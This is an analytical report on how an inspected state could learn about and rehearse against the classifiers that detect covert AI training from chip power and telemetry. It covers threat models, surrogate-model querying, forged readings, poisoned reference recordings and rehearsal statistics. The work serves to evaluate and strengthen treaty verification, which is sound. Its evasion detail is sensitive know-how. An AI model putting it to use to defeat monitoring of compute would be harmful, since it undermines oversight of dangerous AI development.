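# Attacker knowledge and private testing when the inspected state hosts the AI workload classifier

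## What a workload classifier does and what it means for the inspected state to host it

A workload classifier is a program that takes measurements from computer chips, such as the power they draw, and identifies the kind of work the chips are doing. Cloud companies already collect such data to tune their services. Researchers who study limits on artificial intelligence want to use classifiers for the harder task of checking whether a state is keeping a promise to restrict the training of AI models. The inspector is the state or international body that relies on the classifier's results. The inspected state, or host, owns the chips and the building that houses them, and the monitoring equipment is on its territory.

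### Training, inference and the line between them

Present-day AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the network turns a batch of data into an output. In the backward pass, the chip computes how each weight should change to improve that output, and in the optimizer update it changes them. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question, and needs only the forward pass. Fine-tuning, which refines a finished model on a smaller dataset, goes through all three phases, and the classifiers in this literature count it as training.

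Training also uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, because it adds a backward pass that takes about twice the computation of the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one full draft of an agreement that treats the two differently. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. It estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1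 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 days. By the same proportion, a run of 10²⁴ would occupy about 600 chips for 90 days.

Such a cap is meant to slow progress at the frontier while letting people keep the tools they already have, since new capabilities come largely from bigger training runs and better training methods. The same chips also run physics simulations and render graphics. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers classes these uses, along with running already-trained models, as harmless and outside the restriction. The line between training and harmless use is not perfectly clear, because a developer can get better answers from a finished model by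 spending more computation on each one, which a cap on training does not limit. Shutting the chips down altogether would be much easier to verify, but it would be much harder to get anyone to sign such an agreement.

Inspectors would need a classifier because states are unlikely to let them read the code on every chip, for fear of losing code, data and weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers only methods with some prospect of protecting such secrets. Power draw and temperature reveal far less than the code would, but finer measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals to recover a network's architecture and weights, or to reconstruct users' text. A host therefore has an honest reason to insist on knowing what a sensor records,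 even if it does not intend to cheat.

### From signal to verdict

The word "detector" covers the whole chain that produces a verdict: the sensors, their firmware, the data link, the workload classifier and the alarm threshold. Rahman and Tajdari describe one such chain in enough detail to follow it from end to end.

It starts with nine readings, taken once a second from NVIDIA's chips through a standard monitoring interface called NVML. They cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Software then divides the readings into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and reduces each window to 166 numbers, called features. Of these, 117 are plain statistics, such as the average, spread and maximum of each reading. Others describe change over time, such as whether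 memory use climbs, whether power rises and falls in a regular rhythm, and how closely readings match those from ten seconds earlier.

The features that describe time are useful because a simple rule based on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic would wrongly flag many jobs as training. Rahman and Tajdari measured that ratio in 286 configurations of work that was not training, and in 101 of them it fell inside the range typical of training.

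Next, a random forest scores the window. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether power swings by more than a certain amount or memory use keeps climbing. A learning procedure builds each tree from a different random sample of labelled examples, and the forest's score is roughly the share of trees that end at "training". If 280 of 400 trees end there, the score is 0.7. Rahman and Tajdari use 400 trees, and the version they propose for deployment runs two forests in a row, the first to separate AI work from everything else and the second to separate training from inference. The second forest receives only shapes and rhythms, not absolute levels of power or memory, so that it does not learn patterns specific to particular chip models.

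The last component is the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a window. Changing it requires no retraining. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set it low and accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to set it high to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

Other designs follow the same steps but change some of them. Gargiulo and Kulp clamp a current probe around the chip's power cable and sample it ten million times a second for five seconds. In their recordings, the most recognisable part of training is the optimizer update, a quieter stretch probably limited by memory speed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulate a meter much further from the chip, at the power input of a rack or a whole facility, that takes as few as two readings a second. They look for the rhythm of a large training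 run, in which many chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses no examples of training. He fits a model to recordings of the permitted work that the host has declared and flags whatever departs from them. He sets the threshold at the score that 95% of windows stay below in a separate set of recordings of permitted work.

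### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose an inspector tests a detector on 1,000 windows with known contents, 100 of forbidden training and 900 of permitted work. The detector flags 90 of the 100 and 18 of the 900. Its detection rate, the share of forbidden windows that it flags, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of permitted windows that it flags, is 2%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, perhaps to 97% and 5%. Judging a detector requires both rates, since one that flags every window has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

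The chance that a flag is correct depends on how common cheating is. In the example above, 90 of the 108 flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 windows contained training, the same detector would flag 9 of those and about 20 of the other 990, so roughly two in three flags would be false.

Scale makes this worse. One chip produces 17,280 five-second windows a day, and 600 chips produce more than ten million. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, an honest facility of that size would generate over 200,000 false flags a day. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be prohibitive in practice, given the possible consequences of a mistaken report to a regulator.

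Detectors therefore wait for several flags before raising an alarm. Kimpson scores a five-second window every second, starts an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends it after five consecutive windows stay under. False flags are not independent, because an unusual but permitted job looks unusual for as long as it runs, and overlapping windows share most of their data. This makes three or more false flags in a group of five more common than the rate of about one in 13,000 groups that would result if false flags occurred independently 2% of the time. So Kimpson also measures false alarms per hour of monitoring and the fraction of time the monitor spends in alarm, which are closer to what an inspection team would experience.

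The detection rate also depends on choices about what to count. Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, and leaves out windows that contain part of one. That rule is reasonable, but a different one would give a different rate from the same recordings. Anyone comparing two published rates should first check what each one counts, and whether it refers to windows or whole training runs.

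### Where the parts sit and who holds them

The sensors have to be near the chips or on the cables that feed them, so they have to be in the host's building. Everything after the sensors could be somewhere else.

If the detector sits on the chip, as with the nine NVML readings, the host has physical possession of all of it. Gargiulo and Kulp think the main weakness of such readings is that software under the operator's control collects them and could return false values. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes a similar point about the performance counters in current chips, which their designers meant for debugging and which anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and make their results conditional on hardware that nobody has yet fitted for the purpose: a tamper-resistant path for reading the counters, a cryptographic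 signature on the data in transit, and a start-up check that the monitoring software is genuine.

When the sensor is a box beside the chip, such as a current probe, power meter or network tap, the inspector owns it and has vetted it, but it stays in the host's building. Kimpson and colleagues prefer these sensors because the inspector need not trust the chip and existing data centres could add them. But Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an inspector would need physical access to the monitored hardware, tamper protection for the probe, and probably continuous on-site monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds inspectors' own cameras and jointly monitored gates, mainly to prevent anyone from removing, adding or modifying chips.

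The remaining option is to send the readings to the inspector's own site for analysis. Only the inspector then holds the classifier's parameters and threshold, which never enter the host's building. The readings still leave from the host's site, however, where the host may be able to copy them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related scheme, which checks records of declared work and does not classify signals. A device on the data centre's link sends hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the traffic to a separate verification cluster, and the inspected party receives a copy of them through a passive tap on that connection. A host in that position knows exactly what evidence has left the building, even if it does not know what happens to it afterwards.

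The host's possession of the hardware also matters before the detector goes into service. An inspector can fit a classifier on its own chips and hope that it transfers to the host's. Under Kimpson's method, the inspector instead makes reference recordings on the host's chips while the host runs the software. Kimpson found that a host that corrupts those recordings can prevent the monitor from detecting hidden training without causing any alarms on permitted work.

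### The host compared with a cloud customer

Much of the early thinking about workload classifiers was about monitoring the customers of cloud companies. Rahman and Tajdari compare this case with monitoring a state. A cloud tenant controls its own programs, but not the operating system or the hardware they run on. The provider, which does the monitoring, owns the facility, controls its physical security, firmware and network, and can cut the tenant off. Heim and colleagues judge that a customer could reshape its workload to avoid some kinds of monitoring, probably with some loss of performance, but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the record of which hardware it rented and for how long.

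Under an international agreement, that is reversed. The host is the hardware operator, Rahman and Tajdari's other suspect, and it controls both the site and the whole software stack. In April 2026, Ansari rated workload classification as already deployable in cooperative clouds but undemonstrated against operators who disguise their work.

The obvious danger is that the host tampers with the classifier, and most of the proposed hardware protections address this. A separate danger is that the host practices evading it in private. A tenant normally has to test a disguised workload on the provider's machines, where the provider's classifier can flag it. A host can build an exact or approximate copy of the classifier and test its disguised workloads on that, without the inspector ever learning of the trials. Seals and signatures do not prevent this, because even if the installed sensor reports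 accurately, the host can still practice on an identical chip elsewhere.

Private testing might not break the rules of the MIRI draft, which requires monitoring only for concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents (roughly $500,000, according to Scher and colleagues) and requires no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each ran their experiments on a single chip.

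To say how well a detector would work, an evaluator must first settle what the host knows about it and how often the host may have practised against it. The host may have query access (it submits work and gets verdicts back), gray-box knowledge (it knows the design but not the parameters), or white-box knowledge (it knows everything except a named secret). Rahman and Tajdari tested a white-box attacker and called this a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the classifier. The LessWrong forum post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* treats the same knowledge as the normal starting assumption. If the detector stands in the host's own building for years, the host may be able to gain this knowledge without stealing anything.

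## Listing what the inspected state can learn and naming the threat model

Labels such as white-box and gray-box are shorthand for a list of what the attacker knows. Without writing out that list, an evaluator cannot explain why a label fits or when it will stop fitting. For a workload classifier, the list has eight entries: the sensor, its firmware, the feature set, the model parameters, the training data, the threshold, the alarm history and the collection schedule. The last two are easy to forget because nobody builds them as components. The alarm history records which workloads the detector has flagged, and the collection schedule covers when the detector takes readings and which of those readings anyone examines.

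The evaluator notes beside each entry how the host could learn it. The host may have physical access to the device or may have vetted it before letting it in. It may also buy the same parts, read the published papers and code, recruit someone on the inspector's side, or watch which workloads lead to a follow-up inspection. Each note needs a date, because whatever the host learns stays useful until the inspector changes that part of the detector.

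### The detector part by part

The host can learn nearly everything about the sensor. The nine NVML readings are available on every NVIDIA chip since the Pascal generation of 2016, so any state with a spare chip of the right model has the same sensor. In the experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp, the inspector owns the probe and the operator keeps full control of the chip it measures. A host in that position has little need to open a probe in a sealed box, which is harder to do without leaving traces, because it can clamp a similar probe around the same kind of cable in another building. The parts can be ordinary. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, checked their power readings against a consumer smart plug.

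Firmware is the code inside the sensor or chip that turns a physical signal into numbers, and it determines how the device averages and rounds them. Many devices use secure boot, a start-up check that lets them run only firmware the manufacturer has signed. This stops the host from changing the code but not from reading it. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and scan each layer under an electron microscope, including the memory that stores the firmware. They propose this as a way to check that hardware matches its stated design, but a state laboratory could also use it on an inspector's device.

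The host may be able to learn the feature set just by reading published work. Rahman and Tajdari publish the make-up of their 166 features, the window lengths and the settings of the random forest. An inspector could add unpublished features, and the host would have to guess which ones. But every feature is calculated from readings that the host can also take, which limits how far wrong the guess can be.

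The model parameters are the trained decision trees or network weights. If the classifier runs on the host's machines, they are stored there too. Rahman and Tajdari want the start-up check to cover them, so that the host cannot swap in a version that labels everything as inference. That check protects the parameters from alteration, but keeping them secret would take separate measures. If the parameters stay at the inspector's own site, the host has to steal them or find an insider. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes in the worst case that both sides are states with the most advanced hacking capabilities. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence services among the inspector's best tools for detecting cheating, and the host has intelligence services too.

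The host can get training data fairly easily. Kimpson has published his recordings, 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours, which include several kinds of disguised training as well as honest work. Rahman and Tajdari have published the source code of their workloads. All 1,404 of their runs took about 117 hours of chip time, or about five days on one chip, so a host without the original recordings could make similar ones with little chip time. Where the inspector makes reference recordings on the host's own chips, as in Kimpson's method, the host can record the same runs.

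The host may be able to calculate the threshold. States that fear false accusations will probably want to agree on a false-alarm rate, or at least on a rule for setting the threshold. If the rule is Kimpson's 95% cut-off, anyone who has the fitted model and the recordings can work out the threshold.

The host can learn about past alarms from how the inspector reacts to them. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware fault or a software misjudgment. He therefore wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. Any workable agreement probably needs something like this, but it also tells the host about every serious alarm and roughly what set it off. An inspector can make alarms harder to infer by making some visits at random.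 If four visits a year follow alarms and twelve do not, there is only a one-in-four chance that a given visit was prompted by a workload that looked suspicious.

The collection schedule matters only if the inspector does not examine everything. A device that switches on at intervals draws power from the host's building and sends data over the host's cables, and the host may notice both. Cankaya's design avoids this problem by recording everything and choosing the sample afterwards, so there is no choice for the host to discover while the work is running.

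### Why vetting matters most

Vetting deserves the most attention of the ways to learn about a detector, because an honest host will insist on it. Baker and colleagues warn that a network tap or power sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. No state will allow a rival's sealed electronics into its most valuable data centres without checking them. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties agree on one device design that is as simple as possible, open-source, vetted by both sides and perhaps jointly developed. The host would then check that the installed devices match the design by scanning them, taking a random sample apart, and overseeing their manufacture and assembly.

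A host that has done all this has the blueprints, has watched the production line and has taken working units apart in its own laboratory, all openly and by right. The evaluator does not need to estimate how well the host's spies could obtain the design, because the agreement already gives it to the host.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the owner uses the chip. According to the paper, the system would have to be fully open-source and auditable for all parties to trust it. Its main secrets would be cryptographic keys, especially the private key each device uses to sign its claims, and the enclosure would wipe these secrets if anyone tried to break in.

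Petrie and Aarne (2025) turn this into engineering requirements in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The system must contain no backdoors for surveillance or control and no deliberate security flaws, and third parties must be able to verify that it works as intended. Petrie and Aarne prefer dedicated hardware blocks that outsiders can audit over functions spread throughout a proprietary chip, which would be harder to examine.

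In their scheme, updates also need approval from a set number of parties named in advance. If the host is one of those parties, it is likely to ask to see each new version before voting on it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update every three months or stop working. If the host reviews each version, an inspector who changes the classifier often to stay ahead of the host would be submitting every change to it for review.

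An honest host also has a reason besides fear of espionage to ask how the classifier behaves. It will have to answer for every false alarm, so it will want to try the classifier on its own permitted work before it signs. Cankaya thinks the system must be tested to find the typical false alarms and their causes. Depending on how the parties arrange the tests, the host may see the classifier's verdicts, its scores or the whole program.

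Vetting does not reveal everything to the host, however. The host has to vet whatever enters its building and whatever could carry its secrets out. A current probe does not need to contain the classifier, so the host can inspect the probe thoroughly without learning the classifier's parameters. But the inspector needs somewhere to do the analysis. If it does so on the host's site, Baker and colleagues expect both sides to want much the same scans and disclosures as for the sensors, and they think these will be harder to carry out on complex analysis chips.

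Moving the analysis off-site helps the inspector less if the readings are sensitive. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspector supplies and secures the computers, while the host supervises their use and restricts what information leaves. The host's representatives could even check the operators' screens. Baker and colleagues add that a host that knows which tests the inspector will run can predict some of the results, and so can notice if the inspector extracts more than agreed. The host can therefore cite the need to protect its secrets as a credible reason to see the tests.

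Cankaya, by contrast, treats any digital chip that a party did not make at home as untrustworthy to that party, even after inspection. Each side instead relies on physical guards, on repeating the same calculation on separate machines, and on strict limits on what can leave the building. The host also receives a copy of everything the inspector's network taps send out. In principle, a host with these protections has less need to read the inspector's code. It would still know the sensors, because both sides inspect the analog parts, but it might never see the classifier's parameters. An evaluator therefore has to ask what "mutually vetted" means in each case, because the host may have read the whole program or only checked a cable clamp.

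### What each kind of attacker can compute

A white-box attacker, who lacks at most a named secret key or random draw, can take any recording, run the actual classifier on it and get the actual score. It can see which features pushed the score up and how far the result was from the threshold, and it can repeat this as often as it likes without anyone noticing. (How much that rehearsal is worth is a separate calculation.)

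What the inspected state has to guess depends on which secret the inspector has kept. A secret signing key prevents the state from forging sensor readings but does not make a disguised workload easier to spot. A secret random draw prevents it from knowing when the inspector will look. Suppose the inspector examines 1% of hours, chosen at random, and would certainly recognise undisguised training in any hour it examined. A state that trains openly for 100 hours then has about a 63% chance of being caught. This gives the state good reason to disguise its training all the time and accept the overhead of doing so. But if its disguise triggers the classifier no more often than permitted work does, the inspector gains nothing by examining more hours.

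The most important kind of gray-box knowledge for this subject is sometimes called translucent-box knowledge, where the attacker knows how the inspector trained the classifier but not the resulting parameters. The attacker may know the features, the type of model and the kinds of workload in the training data. It can then train its own classifier the same way and study that, but it must guess where its version differs from the inspector's.

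On ordinary work, the difference may be small. Rahman and Tajdari trained two types of classifier on the same features and found 98.21% accuracy for the random forest and 98.14% for XGBoost, another method that combines many decision trees. Each classifier can only answer training or not training, so the two disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, which means they must agree on at least 96% of windows. This is weaker evidence about the windows a cheater cares about, which lie close to the decision boundary, where two good classifiers are most likely to disagree.

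Rahman and Tajdari's white-box experiment shows why the label should also name the version of the classifier. They let the attacker examine one classifier, which then caught between 6% and 100% of the disguised training, depending on the disguise. They retrained it on some of the new disguises and tested it on the rest. Average detection was 43% for one family of disguises and 87% for the other. After retraining, the attacker knew the recipe and an earlier version but not the parameters in use, which is closer to gray-box. A host that obtained the detector two years ago, before several rounds of retraining, is in a similar position.

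If the host has only query access, the evaluator should record which outputs the host can see, because scores contain much more information than verdicts. A verdict of "training" or "not training" carries at most one bit. If the score is the share of 400 trees that vote for training, it can take 401 values and carry nearly nine bits. A score also shows the host when a change has made the workload look slightly more like permitted work, even if the change is too small to alter the verdict.

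With either kind of output, the attacker sees results only for the workloads it submits. It must guess the results for other workloads, as well as the classifier's features, its parameters and, if it sees no scores, its threshold.

### How queries add up to a surrogate model

A surrogate model is an imitation of the classifier, trained on the classifier's outputs. The attacker submits a varied set of inputs, records each result, and trains its own model to give the same answers. The attacker can then study the surrogate with all the freedom of a white-box attacker, and needs the real classifier only to check its conclusions.

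This works because models trained to do the same task tend to rely on similar patterns, so an input that fools one will often fool another, which researchers call transfer. The surrogate may still be wrong about kinds of input the attacker never submitted. The attacker can check for errors by leaving some of the real verdicts out of the training and counting how often the surrogate predicts them correctly. A host whose surrogate gets 99 out of 100 such verdicts right has little reason to steal the original, at least for workloads of the kind it tested.

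A host has advantages that an ordinary user of an online service lacks. It can take the same readings as the sensor, so its surrogate receives the same inputs as the real classifier. It often knows the recipe as well, which reduces how much it must learn from queries. It also knows the correct answer for every workload because it runs them.

The host could also learn about the classifier without breaking the agreement. The MIRI draft leaves training below 10²² FLOP alone, and 600 H100 chips can do about that much in most of a day. A host could lawfully train small models on monitored chips and see whether the inspector reacts. Larger runs that the inspector has approved would also provide examples. To the inspector, this would look like normal use of the facility.

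The host learns faster the more directly it sees the classifier's verdicts. If the classifier runs on the host's site and shows a result for every window, each of the roughly ten million windows that 600 chips produce in a day would become a labelled example. If the host sees only follow-up inspections, it may get a handful of clues a year. Each would arrive late and refer to hours or days of mixed work, and some of the inspections would be random. Both cases count as "query access, verdict only", so the evaluator should record the number of queries as well as the type of access.

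An attacker can also combine kinds of access. With even a few hundred queries, a translucent-box attacker can correct its own classifier where it differs from the inspector's, which is a much smaller task than learning the inspector's classifier from scratch. A detector that looks safe against each kind of access separately may therefore not be safe when the host has all of them.

### Forged readings and disguised workloads

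The discussion so far has assumed that the readings are accurate. A forged reading does not describe what the chip did. In a disguised workload, the readings are accurate, but the host has made the forbidden work look like permitted work. Both cause the detector to miss the training, but they need different protections, and a good result against one is no evidence about the other.

A host that can forge readings needs almost no knowledge of the classifier. It could send a recording of genuine inference while the chips train, and even a perfect classifier would label the recording as inference. Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on protected counters and signed messages, which are meant to prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari also want each message tied to a one-time number so that the host cannot replay old readings.

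Conversely, a host can still disguise its work when the sensors are perfectly protected, and its success then depends on its knowledge of the classifier. A cheating host wants the inspector to receive an accurate, signed reading of a well-disguised workload.

In *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project description on the research funding site Manifund, the developer of an earlier NVML-based classifier says that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software libraries, and in any operating system running beside the workload, could let an evader insert false readings. The developer proposes separate hardware sensors to prevent this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that neither the host computer nor the chip is trustworthy. It explores four kinds of measurement, based on timing and memory behaviour, from which an inspector might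 still infer how heavily the chip is working.

Cankaya notes that if a cheating host switched off the inspector's equipment, the inspector would notice the missing reports. The host would therefore have to make the equipment produce plausible outputs that stand up to later checks.

Cross-checking one sensor against another helps with both problems. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. For 13 undisguised workloads, the wall reading rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported. A host that falsified only the chip's figures would risk breaking that relationship. During several kinds of disguised training, the rest of the computer used 180 to 230 watts beyond what the chip reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. The plug measured this extra power, but the chip's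 counters did not. The tests used one computer and no forged readings, so they are only indirect evidence that this method can catch forgery.

Some cases are borderline. If the host alters the cable or power supply so that the probe no longer measures what the chip draws, the reading is false even though the probe works, and it makes sense to count this as forgery. The host could also corrupt the recordings from which an inspector builds its reference model, which Kimpson showed can blind his monitor. This case is different because the readings on the day of the cheating may be true and the parameters secret, but the classifier has learned from bad examples. The evaluator can cover such cases by noting, for each part of the detector, whether the host can change it as well as whether the host knows it.

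### Three designs, part by part

The table below applies the list to three designs. In the first, the classifier runs on the host's own machines and reads the chips' counters, as in Rahman and Tajdari's proposal. In the second, the inspector places a vetted current probe in the host's building and sends the readings to its own site, where it keeps the classifier. The third design adapts Cankaya's structure. Devices on the site record everything, the host stores the records, and the inspector keeps short digital fingerprints of them so that the host cannot alter them later. The inspector then demands a random sample and runs a workload classifier on it, whereas Cankaya's system would check the sample by recomputing the work. The algorithm in this design is public and only the random choices are secret, as *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* recommends.

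| Does the host know the... | All on-site | Sensor on-site, analysis elsewhere | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Yes, it owns the chip | Yes, it vetted the probe | Yes, it vetted the devices |
| Firmware | Yes, by possession or vetting | Yes, by vetting | Yes, by vetting |
| Feature set | Yes, the code is on its machines | Partly, from published research | Yes, it is public |
| Model parameters | Yes, unless encryption protects them | No, barring theft or an insider | Yes, they are public |
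| Training data | Mostly, from published data or its own copies | Partly, including any recordings made on its chips | Mostly, from published data or its own copies |
| Threshold | Yes, it is in the program | Roughly, from the agreed false-alarm rate | Yes, it is public |
| Alarm history | Yes, if verdicts appear on-site | Slowly, from follow-up inspections | Yes, for the samples it has handed over |
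| Collection schedule | Yes, collection is continuous | Yes, if it can watch the data link | No, until the inspector makes its choice |
| Threat model | White-box | Gray-box, with slow verdict-only queries | White-box except for the random draw |

Another entry is whether the readings are true, and the three designs differ here too. The on-site design depends on protected counters that current chips do not have. A probe that belongs to the inspector removes that dependence, but both the probe and the cable it measures need physical guarding. In the random audit, the fingerprints stop the host from rewriting a record later, but they do not help if the device recorded something false in the first place.

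For the second design, the evaluator's statement might read: "The host knows the sensor and its firmware and can guess most of the features. It does not have the parameters. It sees about ten follow-up inspections a year, some of them random. It cannot alter the readings as long as the seals and cameras hold." These sentences give an opponent much more to dispute than a label alone would, and later events can show any of them to be wrong.

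The entries for the second design are also the least stable. If the host tries out the classifier before signing and sees scores, it can query faster and learn more from each query. If it then insists on reviewing each update, it may also learn the parameters. A single theft would reveal them in a day, and the inspector may not find out. An evaluator who rates this design as gray-box should say how long that rating is likely to hold and how soon the inspector could retrain after a leak. There is dispute over whether to skip the exercise and assume full knowledge from the start. The answer depends partly on how much of the right-hand side of the list the inspector can protect.

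## Working out what private trials are worth to a cheating state

Knowledge of a detector is more useful to the host if it can also practise against the detector. Cankaya raises this as a complication for his own design. A cheating state can secretly test attacks on replicas of the verification equipment, and would then try only those that had proved reliable on the real system.

This is a problem for Cankaya because his design relies on deterrence. He borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary wants to cheat but has too much to lose if caught, so it holds back when the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If the harm to the host from exposure were ten times the value of a successful training run, cheating would stop being worthwhile once the chance of detection passed about 10%.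 A detector that catches 43% of attempts is well above that threshold, but rehearsal may let the host lower the rate below 10% before taking any risk.

### Five live attempts or 300 private ones

The calculations here are illustrations, and nobody has measured these quantities on a treaty detector.

A host without a replica has to try its disguises on the deployed detector. If each attempt has a 43% chance of detection, the average for the hardest family of disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the host's chance of remaining undetected is 57% after one attempt, 32% after two, and about 6% (0.57⁵) after five. Applying the 43% figure to a whole attempt is a simplification, because their classifier judges windows of a minute or less.

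Suppose the host has a replica of the detector, and only 1 in 100 variants of some disguise evades it. A variant picked blindly for a live attempt would have a 1% chance of working. With the replica, the host can try 300 variants offline. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The 297 or so failures use chip time but have no other consequence for the host.

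The host can then run the successful variant 300 more times. If the replica flags none of those runs, the host can be 95% confident that the variant's true detection rate is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after n clean runs. A variant with a true detection rate of p gets through n independent runs with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ and falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

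Private trials take very little compute if the runs are short. Rahman and Tajdari's runs averaged five minutes of chip time, so 600 runs of that length would take 50 GPU-hours, or 50 hours on one AI chip.

### How much rehearsal a 90-day run needs

A 1% daily detection rate is too high for a host that wants to finish a long training run undetected. At that rate, the host gets through 90 days with a probability of 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. For a 90% chance, the daily rate p must satisfy (1 − p)⁹⁰ = 0.9, which gives about 0.12%.

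To show by the rule of three that the rate is that low, the host needs roughly 2,600 clean trials, each lasting a day. On eight-chip nodes, each trial uses 192 GPU-hours, and all of them together use about 490,000. A site with 100,000 chips supplies that much compute in about five hours, but the trials would still take at least a day and occupy about a fifth of the site. For a run of any length, the host needs about 28 clean days of rehearsal for each day it plans to cheat.

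Disguising the work slows it down, which leaves the host exposed for longer. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four kinds of disguise on several models and found that they cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The table applies those two figures to a run that would take 90 days undisguised, assuming the host adds no chips to make up the time.

| Loss of training speed | Length of run | Highest daily detection rate for a 90% chance of success | Clean day-long trials needed | GPU-hours |
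|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 0.12% | 2,600 | 490,000 |
| 28% | 125 days | 0.08% | 3,600 | 680,000 |
| 69% | 293 days | 0.04% | 8,300 | 1.6 million |

"Detection" in this table has to mean an alarm serious enough to prompt an inspection. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a single honest chip would set off about 245 alarms in 90 days. A cheating host can therefore set off some alarms without prompting an inspection, as long as it does not stand out from honest facilities.

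A site of 100,000 chips would itself be monitored, so the host needs to run its trials elsewhere. It could use clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. One such cluster holds two eight-chip nodes and would need about three and a half years to run 2,600 day-long trials. A state that spread the trials over 160 clusters could finish in about eight days, using hardware worth roughly $80 million at the price that Scher and colleagues give. Each trial would use around 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the draft's approval threshold. An inspectorate that noticed 160 coordinated clusters might well treat them as one facility.

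If trials on eight chips were a poor guide to a run on 600, the state would have to rehearse on 600. Running 2,600 days of trials at that scale would take about 37 million GPU-hours, some 28 times as many as the forbidden run. It would also be pointless, because a state that could hide 600 chips for 90 days could train the model on them instead of at the monitored site. Private trials are most useful to a state with enough hidden chips to practise on but too few to do the training.

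### Why one day's result predicts the next

A trained random forest gives the same score whenever it receives the same readings. If the host runs the same disguised job on the same chips every day, the readings differ only by noise, so a job that passes one day will probably pass the next. Raising 0.57 to the fifth power is therefore inappropriate, because it assumes that the attempts are independent.

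An average detection rate of 43% may combine variants that are detected at very different rates. At one extreme, the detector always flags 43 variants in 100 and never flags the other 57. A host that picks one variant at random and keeps using it would then have a 57% chance of evading detection, whether it makes five attempts or 500. If each attempt instead had an independent 43% chance of detection, the host would have a 6% chance of evading detection five times. Real disguises probably fall between these two cases. The wide spread of detection rates in Rahman and Tajdari's white-box round suggests that much of the variation is between variants rather than between repetitions of one variant.

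The dependence also reduces the computing needed for rehearsal. Suppose the host thinks a candidate has a 10% chance of being invisible to the detector and would otherwise be flagged on 10% of days. A visible candidate would pass 60 days of trials with a probability of 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, so after 60 clean days the host can be about 98% sure that the candidate is invisible. Those trials take about 11,500 GPU-hours, which is 2% of the earlier figure. This reduction depends on the candidate being either invisible or flagged on 10% of days. A variant that the detector would flag on one day in 200 would probably also pass 60 trials, and only the longer rehearsal would expose it.

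An evaluator who multiplies daily detection chances together will therefore expect a detector to catch a repeated disguise sooner than it actually does. The calculation is sounder if something changes from day to day, such as the classifier's parameters after retraining or the hours an inspector picks for a random audit.

### Why the best variant looks better than it is

A host that tries many variants and keeps the best one will tend to overrate it. Suppose again that the host has 300 variants, and that it tests each one five times. This time, 3 variants truly evade the detector, and the detector flags the other 297 on 43% of runs, independently. About 6% of those 297, or 18, will pass all five tests by luck. The host then has 21 variants with perfect records, of which only one in seven works.

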